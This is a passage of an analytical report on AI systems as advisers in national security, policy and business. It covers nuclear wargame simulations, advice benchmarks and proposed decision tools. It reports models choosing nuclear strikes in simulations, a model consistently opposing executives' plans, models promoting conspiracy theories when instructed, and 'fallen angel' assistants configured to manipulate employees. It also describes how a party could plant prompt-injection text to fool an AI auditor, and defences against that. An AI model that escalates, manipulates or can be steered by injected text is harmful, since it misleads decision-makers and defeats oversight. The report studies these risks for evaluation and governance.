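Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models never chose any of the eight options involving a concession. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of their choices.

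GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four games against other models. With one, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight games. A government that tested this model only without deadlines would have learned very little about how it behaves in a crisis. Payne concedes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have mattered too. Each model also appeared only 14 times, counting a game against itself as two.

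All-out nuclear war was rare and mostly accidental. The game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, to simulate a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks happened this way, although it had already chosen a drastic action each time. Gemini launched its one all-out attack deliberately.

The models also had to predict their opponents' moves. On one turn, Gemini's output included a warning that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might be hiding a real strike, but Gemini predicted only a threat, and GPT-5.2 attacked. Someone who had asked Gemini only for its forecast would not have seen the warning.

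### Why the models escalate

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes models' difficulty de-escalating to the texts they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and they cover much less about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and officials' private doubts rarely appear in training data.

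League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the games instead. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed.

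They ran each version only a few times, so their result is close to anecdotal. But Lamparth and colleagues had found something similar. When they gave GPT-3.5 the president's priorities, which put protecting American service members first and avoiding escalation last, it fired on Chinese vessels more often than with no priorities.

Payne's games also had winners and losers, which gave the players a reason not to concede. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with and without a deadline, though it could win or lose in both cases. League and Dawson's players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's picked from a list. League and Dawson propose a few hundred games with a single model, varying the goals and the format separately. This would be cheap, and the results would matter for advice, because officials can fix much of the problem by asking a better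 question if the goal causes the escalation, but will need a different model if the training texts cause it.

Panda and Reddie add that games between models are evidence of how models behave, but not much evidence of how human leaders would fight. League and Dawson agree, but think models are worth studying because decision-makers will increasingly work with them. In their Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history in this way is of little use as an adviser in a crisis without a precedent, such as one over superintelligence.

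### Models that recommend

Two benchmarks come closer to testing advice, because their questions are about what a government should do. Both come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Some models recommended force much more readily than others. The models also often recommended milder action when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain. An American official who used one of these models to predict China's next move might therefore have expected too mild a response.

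The second, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, covers nuclear policy. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 151 scenarios, putting different countries in the same situation, and repeated every question five times. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack between 8% and 23% of the time. Two of the five options were nuclear, so random picks would have produced a nuclear recommendation 40% of the time. Nearly all of the nuclear recommendations were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear attack most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

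These rates are far lower than Payne's games might suggest. The two tests differ in too many ways to say why. For example, a model answering a single question has no twenty earlier turns of threats to respond to and no game to lose. A low rate isn't necessarily good, since a nuclear threat might be the right advice in some of the scenarios. Jensen and colleagues make no claim about which answers were correct.

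The inconsistency is easier to judge. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. If every question were equally difficult, a model would give its usual answer about 84% of the time. An official who asks once can't tell whether they have received that usual answer. Asking five times takes almost no effort and would at least show when the model's advice is unstable.

Language can also matter. According to Jensen and colleagues, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Two allies who consulted the same model in their own languages might get conflicting advice, and each might think the advice was neutral.

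Users can also change the advice on purpose. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model from Mistral. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and took fewer than 50 extra words.

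Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature, but one small model in one game is weak evidence for that. They also didn't measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so a model that surrendered immediately would have scored very well. If 50 words can make a model so much more cautious, another 50 could presumably make it more aggressive. Whoever writes the standing instructions for a ministry's AI system may then influence its advice more than the minister who asks the question.

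### What governments use AI for

The best-documented government use is the much more ordinary task of sorting replies to public consultations. In 2025 the Scottish Government was the first to try Consult, a tool the British government built for this task, on more than 2,000 responses to a consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Consult proposed a list of themes, officials corrected it, and Consult then assigned each response to the themes. Officials checked the results by hand, and the British government reported that the differences between their judgments and Consult's barely affected which themes were most common.

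This is good evidence that AI can do the sorting, but it doesn't show that ministers made better rules as a result, which would be much harder to measure. Agreement about common themes also doesn't fully test the sorting. A tool could rank the themes perfectly but miss one surgeon's warning about a dangerous loophole, which may be more useful to a minister than the same familiar complaint from 500 people.

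Some ministers consult chatbots directly. In March 2025 New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. That August, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used AI services for a second opinion. Neither case shows that a chatbot's answer changed a decision.

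The Straits Times doesn't report what the forecasting firm Mantic did for the British government or whether anyone acted on it. It does report that the firm's large American client receives likely scenarios for regulation in its industry. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane, whose firm sells AI forecasts, thinks such forecasts are "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, because some customers use them when they trade.

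Rivera and colleagues report that the US Defense Department tested five language models in a simulated conflict in 2023, and that a colonel on the team told Bloomberg the military could deploy one "in the very near term". According to Elbaum and Panter, by 2025 American national security agencies were using commercial models, and developers were building systems to help senior officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action. The State Department had a hub that encouraged diplomats to experiment with AI. These reports show that people in these institutions use AI or intend to, but not that it has improved or worsened a decision.

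Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises cover the final order, but they don't stop a model from summarising the intelligence or drafting the options that a president sees, and a president is unlikely to choose an option that isn't on the list.

Using AI to help officials practise may be safer. In November 2025, defence attachés from NATO countries played out an Arctic crisis against an adversary run by an off-the-shelf AI system. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) says the exercise was meant to test whether the AI could behave like a real state, not to evaluate the attachés' decisions. Panda and Reddie also favour keeping people as players and using AI to write scenarios, suggest how an opponent might respond and search the notes afterwards. A bad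 suggestion does little harm in an exercise, and the players can argue about it.

### AI in companies' own decisions

AI supplied some of the evidence behind the pauses and restarts of 2026, such as the results of OpenAI's decoy tests, but providing evidence about a model is different from advising people on what to do. OpenAI's accounts of the August restart list safeguards and test results. Executives may also have asked a model whether to restart, but such a list wouldn't include that.

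Anthropic has used its own models to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, and a decision to slow down could well depend on this measure. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude had led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February.

If the rating model recognised all the work that Claude led but also wrongly credited it with a tenth of everything else, a true share of 18% would appear as 26%. The same error would have produced at least 10% in February, so a constant bias can't explain the rise. A change in the bias could explain part of it, for example if Anthropic switched to a rating model that credited Claude more often or if its staff began to record their work differently. To find out, outsiders would need a sample of the work rated by people.

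*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) tested AI more directly as an adviser to executives on investment decisions. It looked for *escalation of commitment*, the habit of putting more money into a project because one has already backed it. A language model supported escalation in 26% of 2,000 scenarios in which an imaginary vice-president proposed a plan. Most of that support came when the earlier investment had gone well. When it had gone badly, the model favoured more money in only 63 of 1,000 scenarios.

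That is encouraging, because such advice should keep people from putting more money into failing projects. The model's advice after good results was odder. It supported escalation only 5.6% of the time when the vice-president proposed it, but about 86% of the time when the vice-president wanted to switch to something else, so it mostly opposed whichever plan the vice-president proposed. Advice that opposes either plan doesn't help executives choose the better one, though those worried about flattery might welcome some disagreement.

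### What officials and executives report

Surveys cover more decision-makers but rely on what people say about themselves. *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024), by Jonathan Bright and colleagues, surveyed 938 people in British public services. It found that 22% used generative AI at work and that trust in its output was fairly high, at 61%. But most respondents worked in places like schools and hospitals and did not set national policy.

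In a 2025 survey for SAP, a company that sells business software, 44% of executives at large American firms said that information from AI would lead them to override a decision they had already planned. SAP has an interest in a high number, and executives can easily say they would change a hypothetical decision. A better survey would ask them to describe the last decision that AI changed, what they had intended to do before, and how it turned out.

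High trust in AI may not be good. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues in which office workers with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. Hill points out that the survey doesn't show that AI caused the difference. People may sensibly check less when a task is easy and the AI is usually right.

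### Obstacles to adoption

Secrecy is probably the largest obstacle to using AI in national security. A forecast of a rival's next move should draw on intelligence reports, but officials can't simply paste these into a commercial chatbot. League and Dawson note that an agency could run a model on its own computers, which would also stop the developer from changing it without warning. But the agency might then have to do without the newest models, since developers don't always let others hold copies.

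This also makes procurement harder. Governments take a long time to approve software, and testing one model gives them little information about the next. In the nuclear benchmark's crisis scenarios, the two models gave significantly different patterns of advice in 27 of the 28 possible pairings. A ministry that spent a year testing one model would have to repeat much of the work when it upgraded.

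Liability is a problem because the person who signs a decision is responsible for analysis that other people and machines produced. Hill describes how this can go wrong even when everyone does competent work. An engineer might write that a network is secure as long as nobody changes a certain setting. An AI system summarises her report, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, an assistant condenses the briefing into a slide, and the chief executive hears the slide read out. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance of preserving the condition about the setting, the chief executive hears it only 41% of the time.

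Hill calls this loss *qualification attrition*. His paper is theoretical, so the 80% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real rate. Qualifications were also lost before AI, but AI makes summaries so easy to produce that a report may now pass through more of them. Longer documents wouldn't necessarily help, because readers can miss a condition in a 200-page report that they would have seen in a one-page summary. Length matters less than whether the person who signs can still find the assumptions and question them.

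Some leaders would rather not have a forecast, because it could be used against them. If a forecasting system puts the risk of an accident at 12% and the company goes ahead anyway, the forecast could later come up in court, whereas a company that never asked for one can say that nobody knew the risk. Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted internal betting markets as a way to forecast whether projects will finish on time, argues that managers often resist these markets because a public forecast of failure takes away their excuse. More accurate forecasts don't solve this problem and may make it worse, since an accurate warning is harder to explain away.

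Fear of rivals may overcome these obstacles faster than evidence of benefit does. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting firm Preseen, told the news agency AFP that he worries Russia or China might have better systems. American defence planners speak of "decision advantage", which means making better decisions, and making them faster than an opponent can respond. An armed force that adopts AI for this reason will use it mainly when time is short, and GPT-5.2, which accepted defeat in games without a deadline, used nuclear weapons in every game that had one.

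## Tool designs, prototypes and rules for trustworthy assistance

Most of the AI systems in these experiments and simulations were general-purpose chatbots with some added instructions. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a series of essays describing 19 tools that are more specialised. One would track who has been right before, another would simulate the results of a plan, a third would warn people about choices they may regret, and a fourth would check whether a rival is complying with an agreement. All four would need a capable model, as well as data, institutions and trust, which are harder to obtain.

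### A record of who has been right

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a reliability tracker that would collect an organisation's or a person's public statements, date them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then compare the claims with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the speaker did. Users would see a rating for each type of statement and could look up how the tool reached it. For example, a legislator deciding whether to rely on an AI company's promise to monitor its models during training could see how often the company had kept such promises before.

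Forethought thinks this is more or less feasible already, for anywhere from a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person. The AI would have to interpret vague statements consistently, and Forethought's best guess is that it should average over the plausible interpretations. But averaging helps people who are vague on purpose. If an executive says that AI will "transform" medicine within five years, perhaps half of the plausible interpretations will come true, so the prediction gets half credit. An executive whose precise predictions usually failed would therefore get a better rating by making vague ones.

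Random scoring errors would do little damage. If the tool misjudges one statement in ten at random, a speaker who is right 95% of the time will be rated 86%, and one who is right 60% of the time will be rated 58%, so users can still easily tell them apart. Errors biased against one party would do more damage. If the tool wrongly rejects a tenth of one party's true statements and makes no other mistakes, a politician from that party who is right 90% of the time will be rated 81%, while an equally accurate opponent will be rated 90%. The first politician will seem to be wrong almost twice as often as the second.

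The tracker would need an archive that keeps deleted statements, and some protection against lawsuits from people with bad ratings. Speakers might try to improve their ratings by predicting only the obvious, so Forethought suggests also tracking who says interesting things. Unreliable speakers would have a motive to discredit the tracker or set up a more generous rival. The tracker's owner could also abuse it without falsifying scores, by mostly sampling an opponent's worst speeches. Forethought considers an auditable method probably essential, and the audit would have to cover how the tracker selects statements as well as how it scores them.

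### Simulating a plan hundreds of times

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool for scenario planning on demand. A user might ask what would happen if an AI lab paused training for six weeks. The system prompts the user for details that could matter, identifies the main actors, and has language models play them, much as in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. Another model acts as game master and determines the result of each move. After hundreds of games, the system reports how often each outcome occurred and which moments changed the outcome. The user can then revise the plan and run the games again.

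The results depend heavily on the game master. Suppose a rival would join the pause 30% of the time, but the game master has it join 50% of the time. Five hundred games would nearly always give a figure between 45% and 55%. More games would narrow this range around 50% without correcting the model's error, and a user might mistake the narrow range for accuracy. Such errors could be large, given that France invaded Russia in every one of League and Dawson's Napoleonic games.

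Forethought acknowledges that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Until then, developers could run the tool on historical crises, using models trained only on text from before each crisis, and compare its short-term predictions with expert forecasts. These tests would catch some errors, but a tool could pass them and still produce plausible but wrong scenarios for a situation with no precedent.

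The tool might still help planners think of possibilities they would otherwise miss, which is what people have mostly used scenario exercises for. Until someone validates the percentages, it would be safer to show officials the range of outcomes without them.

Governments and companies would probably be the main users, because the tool takes time to use well and may need a lot of computing power. Someone inside the organisation would have to risk their reputation by championing it and get permission to give it confidential information. People could also use it to plan something illegal, such as a coup, and find the weak points in advance.

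### A warning before a mistake

The third tool is an assistant that watches for choices its user may regret. *Design Sketches* (2026), which Forethought labels a rough research note, calls it a "guardian angel". It runs alongside email, chat and documents, and looks for legal, financial, privacy and personal risks, as well as signs that the user is tired or rushed. Depending on how serious the risk seems, it might do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give a full warning. If the user opts in, it can also alert someone they trust.

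Because serious mistakes are rare, even a fairly accurate assistant could give mostly false warnings. Suppose a manager takes 200 actions a day, such as sending messages and approving documents, and one in 1,000 is a serious mistake. An assistant that catches 90% of these mistakes and wrongly flags 2% of other actions would give about four false warnings a day and one correct warning every five or six days. The manager would probably turn it off within a week. For half of the warnings to be correct, the assistant could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 of the other actions. Gentle cues for doubtful cases would make false alarms less annoying, but they would also make correct warnings easier to ignore.

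The assistant also has to learn what its user would regret. Forethought wants developers to train such tools on what people endorse after reflection instead of on their immediate reactions. Users' ratings of Claude suggest that this would work better for people who have acted against their own values than for people who have adopted a false belief, because someone who still holds the belief will endorse it a month later too.

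An assistant like this needs access to nearly everything its user writes, so Forethought wants the data to stay on the user's device where possible. Forethought also describes "fallen angels", similar tools that restrict or manipulate people. For example, an employer could configure the assistant to warn employees that contacting a regulator is risky and to alert a manager. An employee might find it hard to tell that warning from a helpful one.

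Forethought proposes starting with narrow versions, such as a plug-in that suggests waiting before sending an angry email, or a check on expensive trades at a finance firm. The leaders whose mistakes matter most may be among the last to adopt broader versions. Forethought makes this point about a related tool, an AI coach that questions its user's reasoning, because people with fixed beliefs are the least likely to want one.

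### Inspecting a rival without learning its secrets

Confidential inspection is meant to let one party verify that another is keeping an agreement when the other can't show its records without revealing secrets. In Forethought's design, the two hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads the second party's data, asks for anything that seems missing, and reports its answers to both. It also reports whether it had enough access and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. The auditor's operator then deletes the data.

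*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a working prototype that runs an openly available language model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The processor also signs a record of which program it is running, so outsiders can check that nobody has changed it. The two parties first sign a plan listing the data, the steps and the permitted outputs. They then send in encrypted data, and only the agreed outputs come out. In one example, an AI company may learn only what share of a user's conversations are about work.

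A short program can strictly limit what leaves the box, whatever the language model does. If the only output is one yes or no each week, at most 52 bits can leak in a year, about as much as six letters of ordinary text.

When the auditor wrongly flags something, the accused party can submit a correction or propose a second question that would clear up the mistake. For example, a suspicious mention of a public figure might be a product's code name. The prototype's developers think this process can resolve almost any dispute, because some evidence always exists that would disprove a false alarm. That is plausible for a code name, but less so for whether a training run was dangerous, because the parties may disagree about what would count as proof.

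A party could also plant text in its data that tricks the auditor into giving the answer the party wants, an attack called prompt injection. Because the model is openly available, the party could practise on its own copy first. One defence is to choose the auditor at random from several models at the last moment. If the trick works on only one of five models, it succeeds 20% of the time. But AI models often share weaknesses, as the panels of AI judges showed, so the same trick might work on three or four of them.

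The largest gap is that the auditor can check only what it receives. A laboratory could pass every weekly inspection of one data centre while training a forbidden model in another. The developers propose that human auditors with broad access return regularly to make sure the automated checks still cover the laboratory's real systems and to look for new questions to ask. They also say that the demonstration is not secure, since anyone can sign in as both parties, and that nobody with a real motive to break it has tried.

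Two rival states would also distrust each other's processors. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to check AI computations without chips that both sides trust. Devices would record traffic on the network connecting the AI servers, and other machines would repeat some of the computations to see whether the results matched. If 1% of the recorded work were false, repeating 300 randomly chosen pieces would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one false piece. The system would also need physical monitoring to stop anyone from bypassing the recording devices.

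*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of the proposal, argues that which rules the United States and China might discuss will depend largely on which they can verify, especially if the rules cover military systems and a secret violation could bring a strategic advantage. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) similarly argues that investing in verification now could reduce the cost and security risk of future agreements.

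### Checking what institutions tell the public

A similar system could let citizens check their own government. Forethought calls this structured transparency, which would let people hold an institution to account in detail without seeing its sensitive information. An oversight body's AI would compare an agency's internal records with its public statements and report any contradictions without publishing the records.

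Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon accounting system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions of people who ran its branches. An AI with access to the internal records might have noticed evidence of faults while the Post Office was publicly defending the system. But an institution that expected this kind of inspection could be careful about what it wrote down. False accusations could also do harm, so Forethought suggests letting the institution respond with further evidence.

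Developers could test such a tool on old scandals whose internal documents are now public, such as the emails of the energy company Enron. To find out how often it makes false accusations, they would also need records from institutions that did nothing wrong, and those are much less likely to be public.

### Turning prototypes into products

Several funders are paying people to build early versions of these tools. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for a 12-week programme in the San Francisco Bay Area, from July 14 to October 3, 2025. The foundation asked fellows to plan and build pilot projects and present them to possible funders, including itself. It hoped some projects would grow into new organisations and was open to supporting people after the programme ended.

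Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists another group of projects. Hydrangea, by Zaria Jalan, labels social media posts whose claims differ from their sources. Mirai, by Cathy Fang, uses an AI version of the user's own voice to challenge their assumptions. Norma, by Jeff Fossett and Jesse Bryant, identifies the moral values behind political claims.

Announcements like these describe what people intend to build, so they are very weak evidence that the tools improve decisions. It would be better to judge a fellowship by how many of its tools strangers still use two years later, and whether any of those tools did well in a controlled trial. A team can build a prototype in twelve weeks but probably needs longer to earn a government department's trust.

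### Testing an adviser's honesty

People need some way to compare tools if they are to decide sensibly which to trust. Forethought proposes public tests of what it calls epistemic virtue, which includes being well calibrated, clear and unbiased, and not flattering or manipulating users. Many of these tests change one detail that shouldn't matter. For example, a tester could give a model the same 200 safety plans twice, attributing them first to the model's own developer and then to a rival. If the model approves 70% of the plans when they are attributed to its developer and 60% when they are attributed to the rival, it is biased towards its developer. The tester can detect this bias without knowing which plans are good.

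This makes the method suitable for questions of strategy and politics, where the correct answers aren't known. But a model can pass by being equally wrong about both versions. Forethought therefore also wants to score models' forecasts, and to measure precision by listing every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and checking each one. Developers may train their models to do well on any published test, so Forethought suggests changing the tests periodically.

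In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of this kind, in which models are asked for help with the same task from opposing political positions, such as arguing for and against a policy, and the quality of the two answers is compared. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic released the test so that others could repeat it, which was important because it had used its own model, Claude, to grade the answers.

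People's own impressions can be different. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a model could help both sides equally when asked to and still lean one way when asked a neutral question. People may also consider an answer slanted when it is simply correct. But when evaluators from both parties see the same slant, developers can't easily dismiss it as one side's complaint.

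A reader also told Forethought that everyone could trust these tools to be free of subtle biases only if they ran on a separate model with fully public training data. Public data would help researchers investigate a suspected bias, but it wouldn't make biases obvious, because nobody can read trillions of words and predict how a model trained on them will behave. A separate model might also be less capable than the leading ones, so users would have to weigh its openness against the risk of worse advice.

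### Sources to follow and premises to change

Tests measure an AI tool's average performance, but an official has to judge a particular piece of advice. Making the sources of that advice easy to follow can help. Forethought calls this provenance tracing. A system would break a document into separate claims, follow each one back through its citations to the original data, and flag problems such as two sources that cite only each other.

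This would address the loss of caveats that Hill describes. A chief executive who read on a slide that a network was secure could trace the claim back to the engineer's report and find the condition she attached to it. It would also be a clear improvement on Grok's fact-checks, most of which cited no source.

Errors can build up along the chain, though. If the AI follows each link correctly 95% of the time, it will follow all six links in a chain correctly only about 74% of the time. Cost is also a constraint. Forethought estimates that a related tool, which highlights misleading sentences, would need about 3 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) to cover an hour's reading, at a cost of at least $1 and possibly hundreds of dollars. That would be too expensive for most people's everyday reading but easily worthwhile for a briefing that a government was about to act on.

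Some advice depends on assumptions that have no source. An adviser should state these so that the user can change them. Take the company that should resume training only if the chance of inadequate safeguards is below 10%. An adviser might recommend resuming because it estimates that chance at 8%. The estimate rests partly on the assumption that no agent will get hold of an employee's password. A security manager who knows that two passwords leaked last month can change that assumption, see the estimate rise to 15%, and see the recommendation change to waiting. If the adviser had not stated the assumption, she would have had to accept or reject the advice as a whole.

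This works only if the listed assumptions actually determine the recommendation. The security manager could test that by changing each assumption to see whether the recommendation changes. If the recommendation stays the same however far she changes an assumption, it probably doesn't depend on that assumption.

### Access for oppositions and smaller states

A trustworthy tool could still concentrate power if only the government of the day, or the richest governments, could use it. Forethought worries that if more computing power keeps producing better foresight, those who can afford the most computing power will use that foresight to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

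How serious this is depends on how quickly the returns to computing power diminish. Suppose a large state uses 1,000 times as much computing power on each question as a small one. If every tenfold increase removes a tenth of the remaining error, the large state's forecasts will have 73% of the small state's error. If every tenfold increase removes half, they will have an eighth of it. Giving everyone a basic version would go a long way towards equal access in the first case but do little in the second.

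Tools based on public information are the easiest to share, because one assessment can serve any number of readers. Tracking 5,000 public figures at $200 each would cost $1 million, which a single foundation could pay. Scenario planning is harder to share because much of its value comes from confidential information, and large states have more of this information.

The Congressional Research Service in the United States and the House of Commons Library in Britain already answer questions from members of any party. They could offer the same AI tools to every member, but an opposition party would hardly use them if the government might see its questions. *Auditor in a box* suggests a partial solution. The operator stores conversations in encrypted form, and only a sealed processor can read them, to answer questions the user has agreed to in advance. An opposition party could then agree to checks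 for dangerous misuse without exposing its strategy.

Smaller states could share an inspection body, as they do for nuclear material through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Without one, they would have to rely on the United States or China to tell them whether an AI agreement was working.

### What developers and governments already require

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down how their models should treat users. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people set for themselves, ruling out even white lies. Claude should also protect people's ability to reason for themselves, present balanced views where relevant, and avoid volunteering opinions on divisive political issues. By default, OpenAI's Model Spec bars models from misleading users. It also bars them from steering users towards an agenda of the model's own, including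 by leaving out relevant facts or viewpoints.

These documents describe what the companies want, but their models don't always comply. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after the constitution, still promoted conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues told it to. Both documents allow a model to write one-sided arguments on request. That is reasonable when a debater asks for help with a speech, but the documents don't protect the person who later hears it. Still, because the documents are public, outsiders can test models against them and complain when the models fall short.

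The companies can also rewrite their documents whenever they like, which they can't do with a law. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban applies only if the technique substantially impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

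Most of the flattery in the experiments would probably fall outside this definition. A chatbot that makes a user slightly too sure they are right in an argument rarely causes provable, significant harm. Regulators would also have to show what the person would have decided without the chatbot, which researchers can rarely do even with a company's own records.

A US executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. A truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledges uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under the neutrality rule, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

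None of these four sets of rules calls for evaluators of different political leanings or gives opposition parties and smaller states access to the tools. Both companies ask their models to be open about uncertainty. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a user can trace a claim to its source or change an assumption.

### Who decides what counts as true

Whoever controls official tests of truthfulness can use them against opponents. The American order, titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, illustrates this danger by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma that models must not favour. A later administration could keep the order's wording about truth but name different ideas as dogma. Because developers sell much the same models to everyone, a company that adjusted its model to win government contracts might also change the answers that hundreds of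 millions of other people receive.

One reply is that a test needn't include any official view of the truth. Swapping the parties' names in a question measures consistency, and forecasts can be scored against what happens. Neither method lets an official mark a disputed opinion as false, but officials could still influence the result by choosing the questions. For example, a test about crimes by immigrants and one about crimes by police officers could both be perfectly consistent and still draw attention to very different failings.

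Another reply is to require agreement between people who usually disagree, as Community Notes does. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) reports that Meta has announced a move from professional fact-checkers to a similar system. A panel of conservative and progressive evaluators could evaluate AI models on the same principle. The panel should also publish each side's score separately. If one side gave a model 95% and the other gave it 55%, an average of 75% would hide the disagreement from users.

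Requiring agreement excludes true statements that one side rejects, and during a pandemic or an election dispute, those may be the statements that matter most. Evaluators could partly avoid this problem by agreeing on the method before they know which side the results will favour, as Finnveden suggested for forecasting systems.

Governments could also require companies to publish test results without setting a pass mark for opinions. The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance on carrying out the order goes some way in this direction, since it relies heavily on documentation from vendors. This approach leaves users to draw their own conclusions, and many won't read the results. It is still safer than an official list of correct answers, and better than having no tests, which would leave developers as the only judges of their own models.
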